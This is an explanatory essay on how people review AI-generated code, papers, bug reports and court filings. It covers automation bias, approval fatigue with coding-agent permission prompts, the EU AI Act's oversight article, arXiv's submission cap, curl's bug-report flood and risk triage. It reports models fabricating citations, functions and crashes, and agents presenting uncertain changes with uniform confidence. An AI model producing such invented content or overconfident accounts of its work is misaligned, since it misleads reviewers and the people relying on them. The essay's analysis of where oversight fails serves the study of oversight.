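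Approving the change at five would be approval in name only, however conscientious the reviewer is. The reviewer could still reject it as too large to review, which takes much less knowledge than approving it properly because they only have to know that they do not understand it. This works only if the team accepts such refusals.

### Why people approve what they have not examined

A reviewer may not understand a change, perhaps because it relies on an encryption method they have never used. A better explanation or a different reviewer would help, but people often do not notice what they fail to understand. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably not work. A reviewer can approve an agent's change without understanding it once it has passed its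 tests. He cites experiments in which people overestimated how well they could explain a sewing machine or a photocopier. If the same is true of code, asking reviewers to explain a change in their own words before approving it would expose some of the gaps in their understanding.

Another reviewer could understand the change but doesn't have time. Smaller or fewer pull requests would solve this problem, while training would not. Sterz and colleagues note that extreme time pressure can remove a person's causal power as well as their knowledge, for example when they have only a fraction of a second to override a system.

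A reviewer with no power to refuse may find a fault and still change nothing. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops it. A team can find out which it has by rejecting a harmless change and checking whether it still goes ahead. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who can override a system may stop doing so if they must file a report each time. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than overseers with a meaningful choice.

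Finally, a reviewer may have the knowledge, time and authority but no longer expect faults, because the last two hundred changes were fine. Giving this reviewer more time achieves little, since they see no reason to use it. They are also hard to identify, because most of their approvals turn out to be correct.

### Automation bias and rare faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting an agent's false claim that a security check is redundant. A reviewer makes an error of omission by failing to notice that the change does not handle expired accounts, because neither the agent nor the scanner flagged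 the problem.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable, since it makes sense to focus on something else when a system is usually right. Sterz and colleagues, drawing on the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, describe how this can turn into "learned carelessness" when nothing bad happens for a while. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work stimulating and giving overseers autonomy, partly to help them stay attentive.

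Better models make the problem worse because reviewers go longer without evidence that careful reading is worth the trouble. A reviewer who checks five changes a day and catches 60% of the faulty ones will find a fault about every seven working days if 5% of changes are faulty, but only about every 33 working days if 1% are.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of a reviewer when faults are rare. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how verifiable an agent's work is by how often human judgements of it agree with the truth, and gives accuracy as an example of such a measure. But when 1% of changes are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time and catches none of the faults. A useful test has to report both the share of faulty changes the reviewer catches and the share of good changes the reviewer rejects.

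The remaining faults may also be harder to see. Spinellis argues that people make mistakes for many different reasons, such as overload or a misremembered rule, and that a colleague who thinks differently will often notice. A model produces likely sequences of text, so its wrong code tends to resemble right code. This explanation is probably incomplete, because developers also train models to write code that works. But that training should lead to the same problem, since training, tests and the agent's own corrections all remove the most obvious faults before a person sees the change. A reviewer who is as careful as ever can therefore catch a smaller share of the faults.

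Reviewers worry about this too. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) held a workshop in which 17 people who had reviewed agents' multi-file changes named the difficulties and voted on which were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes. One complaint was that agents present every part of a change with the same confidence. A human author might admit to being unsure about the date handling, and the reviewer would then know where to look. The workshop was small and recorded opinions, not how many faults reviewers missed.

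### Experiments on people checking machine output

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few controlled experiments on programmers, though the tools it used are now several generations old. The researchers recruited 28 people, most of them students, and gave them three small Java projects containing code by GitHub Copilot. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, such as giving a lion feathers in a zoo program. Participants had 20 minutes per project to find and repair the faults, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code.

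The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%. If the information had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Informed participants did better on eight of the twelve bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the material, averaging 254 seconds of steady gaze per task against 207. Eleven of the 14 uninformed participants never realised that a model had written the code. Across both groups, 11 of the 28 participants praised the code's style and readability, and some rated it above human code. This fits the argument that faulty model code looks good.

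Adding a label takes little effort, so it is encouraging that it seemed to make people more careful. But the study was small and compared the two groups on many measures, so the result could be due to chance. The label may also lose its effect when nearly all code carries it. More importantly, every routine participants checked contained a fault, and their task was to look for faults, so the experiment cannot show how well people stay alert through a hundred correct changes in a row. Even under these conditions, both groups left more than 40% of the faults unfixed, though they may have spotted some that they could not repair in time.

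Research on professionals is still at an early stage. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) is a registered report, which sets out a study's plan before there are results. Its main question is how professionals evaluate the code.

Newer figures are available for permission requests, in which a coding agent asks its user for approval before running a command or editing a file. This is a smaller decision than reviewing a pull request, but the user can still see what the agent proposes and refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that receiving many requests leads to "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic's earlier figure of 93% of requests approved. By August 2026, users approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

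A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Most commands are routine, and if 3% deserved refusal and users refused exactly those, they would approve 97% without making a mistake. Measuring how carefully people review requires showing them commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this, and the software vendor Hyrax relays the results. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

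A safeguard that stops one dangerous command in twenty offers almost no protection, so this is strong evidence that approval can become a formality within a single session. Some caution is warranted because Anthropic used the comparison to justify making the automated check the default, which lets its agent run for longer. Testers may also have less to lose than people working on their own files. If the testers who approved fastest were the ones who reached 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects who got that far. The detection rates leave out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, though Anthropic reports that its system matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested.

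Hyrax reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, and infers that people read plans carefully but approve commands by reflex. Plans may also need correcting more often, because a safe plan can still differ from what the user wanted. Either way, users make one substantial decision when they review a plan, but dozens of trivial ones when they approve commands.

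Experience seems to change how people oversee agents. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Yet Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be replacing approval of every step with looser monitoring, which could work better than approving commands they do not read. Longer runs also give them more opportunities to interrupt.

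### How many faults escape

The number of faults that reach use depends on volume, quality and review together. If N is the number of changes, f the share that are faulty and d the detection rate, then the number of escaped faults is

E = N × f × (1 − d).

The figures below are invented, and each faulty change counts as one fault.

| | Changes | Faulty | Detection rate | Escaped faults | Changes reviewed per fault caught |
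|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 | 33 |
| More changes, weaker review | 3,000 | 5% | 40% | 90 | 50 |
| More changes, weaker review, better models | 3,000 | 1% | 40% | 18 | 250 |

Tripling the volume while review weakens raises escaped faults from 20 to 90. Had the detection rate stayed at 60%, 60 faults would have escaped, so volume alone accounts for 40 of the 70 additional faults and weaker review for the other 30. With better models, only 18 faults escape, fewer than at the start, even though volume has tripled and reviewers miss a larger share of the faulty changes. More volume therefore does not always mean less safety. In this example, safety improves if the fault rate falls below about 1.1%, because volume multiplied by the share of faults missed has grown 4.5-fold.

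However, the detection rate depends on the fault rate. If reviewers who rarely see a fault pay less attention and catch only 20%, 24 faults escape in the last case instead of 18. If they catch none, all 30 escape. Even if they stay as attentive as before, they catch only 12 faults and must review 250 changes for each. Stopping review might then be sensible if all faults did equal harm, but these figures count a misspelt button the same as a command that deletes customers' records. If the faults that better models still make are on average twice as harmful as the old ones, 18 of them do as much damage as 36 did before.

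The formula also leaves out benefits. Some of the 2,000 extra changes may repair old faults that a slower team would have left in place. A heavier load also doesn't necessarily reduce the detection rate. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviews took longer and received more comments after the firms adopted agents.

Companies can easily count their changes, but f and d are harder to measure because undetected faults go unrecorded. Companies can estimate d by planting known faults, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. Without that estimate, a company whose reviewers caught 30 faults cannot tell whether that was most of the faults or a small fraction.

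### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If people often miss faults, a rule that requires their approval could do harm by making everyone feel safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after surveying 41 policies from around the world. The argument concerns government tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

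- People cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong.
- Many policies permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
- That condition makes flawed algorithms acceptable to the public without making them safe.
- When one causes harm, vendors and senior officials can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

In one piece of evidence for the first premise, London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in the United States regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. Causal power without good judgement can therefore make decisions worse. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer do not reliably help either, and in some studies they made people trust wrong answers more.

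Green illustrates the problem of blame with the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable tool.

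Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must justify in writing why it should use one at all, give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. He would ban some uses altogether, because some, such as unjust forms of surveillance, would be unacceptable even with perfect oversight.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is more mixed than critics suggest, and that it is too early to dismiss human oversight because it is not yet clear what makes it effective. People have caught machine errors in several studies, including one Green himself cites, in which child-welfare staff overrode many mistaken scores. Perhaps oversight fails mainly where overseers lack time, knowledge or authority. But Green's practical conclusion still holds if organisations cannot provide those things, or rarely do.

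Green's evidence also applies imperfectly to software. A judge cannot check a prediction about next year, and a defendant in jail has little chance to prove it wrong, but a code reviewer can run the program and prove it has a bug with a single input that crashes it. Green argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one, whereas demonstrating a bug can be much easier than writing a correct program. His argument applies better to questions that running the code does not settle, such as whether a design will be easy to change in two years.

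According to Sterz and colleagues, a reviewer who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a failure is not morally responsible for it, so the four conditions help identify when blaming a reviewer is a mistake. Jarmak similarly advises assigning responsibility only where someone has control. But employers and courts need not follow a philosophical definition, and Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility often works differently. A reviewer given half an hour to review a 2,000-line change should probably record that time limit in writing.

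### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires effective oversight of systems it calls high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in transport and other critical infrastructure. A system is not high-risk just because it is a coding agent, though a company could use a coding agent to write part of a high-risk system.

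Under European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

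- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

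None of this applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. The date for systems that form part of products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I is 2 August 2028. Most of the Act began to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

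The article covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in it about fitting intentions, which are hard to legislate for, and note that the article mentions a system's output but not its input. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight counts as effective, or for when overseers recognise their own automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the article's focus on providers neglects other causes of that bias, such as design and the context in which people work. A provider can supply clear warnings and a working stop button to an employer who then gives each overseer far too many cases. Another article requires employers to choose competent people and support them, but neither article sets a maximum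 workload or a minimum detection rate.

### Whether people keep the skill to review

Effective review also depends on having people who can do it. Many of them learned by writing code, and they may now write much less. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The worry about lost skill long predates language models. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who warned in a 1983 paper on the ironies of automation that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to deteriorate.

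This may not apply to code review. Someone who reads agents' changes all day is still practising, and may see more varied code than before. But a programmer who misunderstands a function while writing code usually finds out within minutes, when the code fails, whereas a reviewer who makes the same mistake and approves the change may never find out.

The risk is probably greater for people who have not yet learned the skill. Wang and colleagues cite a Sonar survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from AI and the most difficulty reviewing its output. These self-reports suggest that experience matters, but not that experienced people lose their ability.

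No study seems to have tracked how many faults programmers still catch after they stop writing code. Such a study could compare programmers who still write code by hand with programmers who only direct agents, giving both groups the same set of planted faults at the start and end of a year. A company that relies on its own records may notice a decline late, because its senior reviewers learned to program before agents existed.

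## Review of papers, bug reports and court filings

Anyone may submit to a preprint server, an open-source project or a court, so the people who check submissions cannot control how many arrive. They have fewer options when they fall behind than a company, which can hire more reviewers or tell its engineers to submit less. Language models have made submissions very easy to produce, but reviewers still spend about as long checking each one. A participant in an OCaml forum thread, *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust*, complained that readers were "putting more effort in reading" than the writer had put into writing.

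### Who pays for the check

A bug bounty, a reward for reporting security flaws, shows how this works. Let p be the chance that a project confirms a report, B the reward, c the reporter's cost of producing the report and k the project's cost of checking it. A reporter who cares only about money submits whenever

pB > c.

The cost of checking does not affect this decision. An employer who paid both people, and valued a confirmed report at B, would want the report only if

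pB > c + k.

A reporter can profit from submitting at much lower odds of success than an employer who pays for both the report and the check would accept. The open-source project curl, which makes a program for transferring data, paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, according to its lead developer (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). Suppose a model produces a report for $5 and checking it takes $200 of someone's time. Submitting then pays if the chance of success is above 0.43%, or one in 230, while the employer would want at least 17.8%, or about one in six. At the reporter's threshold, the project spends $46,000 on checking for every flaw it confirms.

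If writing a report took $200 worth of work, as it might have before language models, the reporter's threshold would be 17.4%. That effort would keep out nearly all the reports that were not worth checking, without the need for a rule. But real reporters also want recognition or want to help, and they may not know how weak their reports are. Stenberg suspects that AI misled many of them.

Review can fall behind even when the people who submit work and the people who review it share an employer. The company that He and colleagues studied asked its engineers to double the number of changes they merged, and human review did not keep up. But an employer that is harmed by the delay can drop such a target, and engineers have a reason not to waste their colleagues' time because they will need those colleagues again.

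When one person both generates and reviews model output, the work of review falls on the person who decides how much to generate. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a maintainer of Perl software describes using AI on his own modules and says he reviewed every change. That is about 27 pull requests a day, or under 18 minutes each in an eight-hour day. He had to repair things the changes broke, so his review missed some faults, but he had chosen the pace and dealt with the consequences himself.

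### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before, or instead of, publishing them in a journal. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is suitable, which is a lighter check than peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives these monthly totals.

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
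| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month and three active submissions. Boboris says people could once write papers only so fast, so moderators only had to restrain the few who submitted far more than most. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

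The reasons concern fairness as well as volume. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault 2026). Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of researchers who split one study into several articles.

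Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but because October has an extra day, the daily rate rose only about 1%. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3% a month. The cap may therefore have slowed growth a little, but one month is too short to tell.

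A cap like this would probably not reduce the total much, because it affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers. Suppose 1,000 people had been submitting five papers each and everyone else 35,000 in total. The cap would remove 3,000 of the 40,000 papers, and ordinary growth among everyone else would replace them within three months. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, expected large collaborations to have different co-authors submit. A cap on every author would prevent this, but a junior researcher could then be unable to submit a paper because a senior co-author had already reached the limit.

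The total is a poor test of the cap if Dietterich is right about how moderators spend their time. Removing 3,000 papers that each take an hour would save more work than removing 10,000 that each take ten minutes. arXiv could test this by publishing how much time moderators spend and how long papers wait.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap lets moderators' time determine how much science enters the record. A laboratory that uses AI and automated equipment well might have three good papers in a month, and would have to hold one back while someone else's two thin papers went through. She also notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. This is probably the part of the rule most likely to improve quality, because a weak paper now uses up a place the author could have given to a better one, though it seems harsh on honest mistakes.

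### Peer reviews written by models

Peer reviewers are usually volunteers too, and some have responded to the load by having models write their reviews. Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests lack of time was one cause.

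In late 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations were written entirely by AI. The two estimates do not establish a trend, because they use different methods and one measures a share of text while the other measures a share of whole reviews. Detection software can also be wrong about a particular review, although an estimate for tens of thousands of reviews can still be roughly right despite some mistakes.

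Model-written reviews shift some of the work of checking back to authors, who have to answer every objection even if no person raised it. These reviews also add less than they appear to, because an author can get a model's criticism before submitting, and submits to a conference partly for the judgement of someone who knows the field. An editor who receives three reviews may think three people have read the paper when only one has.

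### curl and the change from false reports to accurate ones

In September 2025 curl received three or four security reports a week. According to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, seven experienced maintainers assessed them, usually with more than one person on each report, and each assessment took from hours to several days. Most reports did not describe a real security problem.

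The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. If each report took four hours to check, an assumed figure near the low end of Stenberg's range, the checking time per confirmed vulnerability rose from under 27 hours to over 80. Some reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent flaws.

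By October, invented reports had been practically gone since the spring, as Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop*. It is hard to know how much the end of the bounty contributed, because models also became much better at finding real flaws. Stenberg had warned that reports might keep arriving in large numbers without the bounty, and they did. About 10 new reports arrived each day over one weekend in October and the days after it, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes.

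That week's rate was about 20 times the rate a year earlier. At four hours each, 70 reports would take 280 hours, a full working week for all seven members of the 2025 team. Better reports take more time to review, according to Stenberg's slides for a technical meeting, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). A maintainer can quickly close a report about a nonexistent function, but has to think carefully about whether a real bug could let an attacker in. Models are still poor at judging this, although the working demonstrations they often supply do help.

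curl cannot simply stop reading, because ignoring a real vulnerability leaves its users exposed. Instead, since 26 October the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the flood of reports had brought the key maintainers to the brink of what they could manage. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so the change could attract a lot of help. The drawback is that attackers may learn of a flaw before there is a fix, which is why curl still handles the serious ones in private.

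### A 13,000-line change to OCaml

A proposed change can be useful and still be too much work to review. Joel Reymont, a developer, proposed a change of about 13,000 lines to the programming language OCaml to improve debugging. He announced it on the project's forum in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. One reply pointed out that other people were already working on the same feature and that merging his change would take time.

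Gabriel Scherer, one of OCaml's core maintainers, refused the change. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* reports that his reasons included uncertainty about copyright, a poor fit with the project's way of working and a lack of reviewers. At the 300 lines an hour assumed earlier, reading the change once would take 43 hours, or more than four working weeks at two hours a day. Maintainers also have to look after whatever they accept, possibly for years after the contributor has lost interest.

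The maintainers of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, go further. A participant in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, a discussion about OpenStreetMap's website, quotes their policy that an entirely AI-generated pull request has no value because "maintainers could generate the same code themselves if they wanted it". This argument is convincing when a contributor has typed one sentence and forwarded the result, but less so when someone has spent weeks trying different designs and testing them on real programs, since a maintainer would have to repeat that work. In that case, a short description of the problem and the tests might be worth more to the project than the 13,000 lines of code.

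OCaml does not seem to have rejected AI-written code in general. A participant in a later forum thread, *Rejecting AI-generated code*, described the project's policy as fairly lenient and based on merit, and said one core maintainer occasionally used language models for parts such as the tests.

### Security flaws found faster than projects fix them

Since April 2026, Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model called Mythos to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. By early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to a count by the security company VulnCheck cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). About 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed,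 down from about 9% in September, when VulnCheck counted 202 fixed and 2,096 more reported. The share fell because the number of reports more than doubled while the number of fixes rose by only 15.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concludes that Glasswing is overwhelming maintainers, citing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. But the count of 217 fixes is probably too low, since maintainers can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's numbers and found that some of it relied on a reading they do not support. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Many of the reports are recent, so a low share of fixes is partly to be expected even from projects that are coping.

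Reports also face a backlog before they reach maintainers. Anthropic had 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic describes this human review as the rate-limiting step. To get around it, the company sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers with a warning that they might include false positives, compared with 1,862 that it reported after outside review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

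curl shows what direct reporting can mean for a project. On 5 November the maintainers received a single email from Anthropic's scanning service with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them of low severity, and 23 ordinary bugs. They had asked for the scan, and the findings came with demonstrations and often suggested repairs, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes. He adds that someone else would probably have found and reported the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, curl declined to treat 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. This does not contradict the 94.2%, because that figure covers findings that outside firms had reviewed, and a real bug need not be a security problem.

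At curl, the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw, and the team spends most of its time deciding whether the flaw matters. Large companies with paid security teams have been able to assess and fix more flaws. Anthropic reports that one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Some volunteer projects may receive equally good reports but have nobody free to act on them.

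### Invented citations

An invented citation is among the easiest faults to check. A lawyer can search for a case in a few minutes, and a researcher can look up a paper. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025, according to *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*. In May 2026 arXiv announced that it would impose one-year bans on people who submit careless AI-written work. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, welcomed the attempt but doubted that punishment would work given the number of dubious papers.

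Courts have had the same problem since at least 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, two lawyers filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with invented material, which held several hundred by the end of 2025. It includes only cases in which somebody noticed the invented material and a judge wrote about it, so it cannot show what share of filings contain invented citations.

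Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Using a language model does not change that duty, so courts did not need a new rule to punish lawyers who file a model's output without checking it. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to certify that a person checked the citations. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

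A court cannot easily limit how much people file, because that would deny them a hearing. But it can make the person who signed a filing pay for the other side's wasted time, which shifts some of the cost of checking to the person who caused it. This works best on lawyers, who have licences and reputations to protect. It is harder to apply to people who represent themselves, who may not know that a model can invent a case and may have no money to pay.

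### Comparing limits on submission

| Limit | Whom it excludes | Effect on the quality of what people read |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Prolific submitters, good or bad | Better if people hold back their weaker work |
| Fee or refundable deposit | People who cannot pay or send money abroad | Better if submitters can judge their own chances |
| Reputation or endorsement | Newcomers without contacts | Probably better, but well-known people can submit weak work |
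| Disclosure of AI use | Nobody, unless the project rejects such work | Little change once nearly everyone uses AI |
| Closing submissions to outsiders | All outsiders | Better on average, but good outside work is lost |

A deposit addresses the cost problem most directly. If a reporter loses a deposit D whenever the project rejects a report, submitting pays only when pB > c + (1 − p)D. With the earlier $1,150 reward and $5 cost, a $50 deposit raises the reporter's threshold from 0.43% to 4.6%. A non-refundable $50 fee has almost the same effect, with a threshold of 4.8%, but people whose reports are good also have to pay it. Both thresholds are far below the 17.8% an employer would want.

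curl considered an entry fee and decided against it in January. Stenberg's reasons were that international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and that a fee would deter some people with real flaws to report. A deposit would have the same drawbacks, and the project would also have an incentive to reject borderline reports and keep the money. He did not rule out charging later.

Reputation takes no effort to collect, but relying on it is unfair to newcomers. Since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. An endorsement may be harder to get for a careful researcher without contacts than for a careless one with a helpful supervisor.

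Disclosure is the weakest of these limits. It could help a reviewer decide where to look, but Stenberg says AI was involved to some extent in every one of the hundreds of reports curl received over recent months, so a disclosure label could not separate the good reports from the bad ones.

Closing submissions often moves the work of reviewing elsewhere. In late 2025 arXiv stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, which The Decoder describes as the external quality gate. The rule gives arXiv's moderators less to check, but journals and conferences have to check more papers, and some of their reviewers now use language models.

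Automated tests seem better because they reject work for its faults instead of for who sent it. In January, Stenberg wrote that curl's maintainers need not spend any time on a pull request until it had passed about 200 automated jobs, and that AI-written pull requests had not been a problem. By October they had become a problem, and he described a steep rise in pull requests made with AI, some from people who apparently did not understand their own changes. The project now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time. Unlike a monthly quota, this limit lets contributors whose changes are easy to approve submit as often as they like, while those whose work needs many corrections have to finish them before sending more.

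## Reading only part of the output

A project or company that cannot read everything can choose which part to read. It can read a random sample, which gives a trustworthy estimate of how often outputs are faulty but leaves nearly all the faults in place. It can also use risk triage, sorting outputs by estimated risk so that people read only the riskier ones. Triage can show reviewers many more faults for the same amount of reading, but how many remain in the unread part depends on how accurate the sorting is.

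### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a share f of all outputs is faulty and a reviewer reads n of them, picked at random. The chance that all n are sound is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is high, a clean sample is unlikely, so finding one is evidence that f is low. The usual cut-off is the fault rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 / n.

If reviewers find no faults in n randomly chosen outputs, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 outputs the limit is about 1%, which would still allow up to about 10,000 faulty outputs in a million. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 outputs without finding a fault. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours,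 or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

The required sample size does not grow with the volume of output. A clean sample of 300 gives the same 1% limit for ten million outputs as for a hundred thousand. A company whose agents write ten times as much code can therefore measure its fault rate with no extra reading, but if the rate stays the same, it will have ten times as many faults.

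The formula holds only if reviewers notice every fault they read. If they catch a share d of the faults, the limit becomes 3 / (n × d). With a detection rate of 60%, 300 clean readings only rule out a fault rate above 1.7%, and bringing the limit back to 1% takes 500. Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The sample also has to be recent, because a new model or a new kind of task can change the fault rate suddenly.

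Reading 300 outputs out of a million removes hardly any faults. At a fault rate of 1%, the reviewer would find about three and miss about 9,997. The benefit comes from what the company does next, such as withdrawing a batch or taking a model off a task. Sampling therefore suits harms that are frequent enough to show up in a sample and mild enough to correct afterwards. A shop could use it to check whether its chatbot quotes the right delivery times. It is a poor safeguard against an agent that deletes customers' records once in 100,000 changes, because the records would probably be gone long before a sample included one of these deletions.

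### How well a risk score finds the faults

Meta has published the most detailed results on triage. Its Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a code change is to cause a severe incident. Meta first used it to hold back risky changes at times such as Black Friday, when an outage would do the most damage. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of the score on about 181,000 changes from the summer of 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. The table shows the share of those incidents caused by changes that each version would have held back.

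| Changes held back | Random choice | Statistical model using facts about the change and its author | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The tenth of changes that the language model ranks riskiest contains four times as many incident-causing changes as a random tenth. A reviewer who noticed 60% of the faults in that tenth would prevent only about a quarter of the incidents. The half ranked safest still contained between 35 and 47 of the 305 incident-causing changes, depending on the model.

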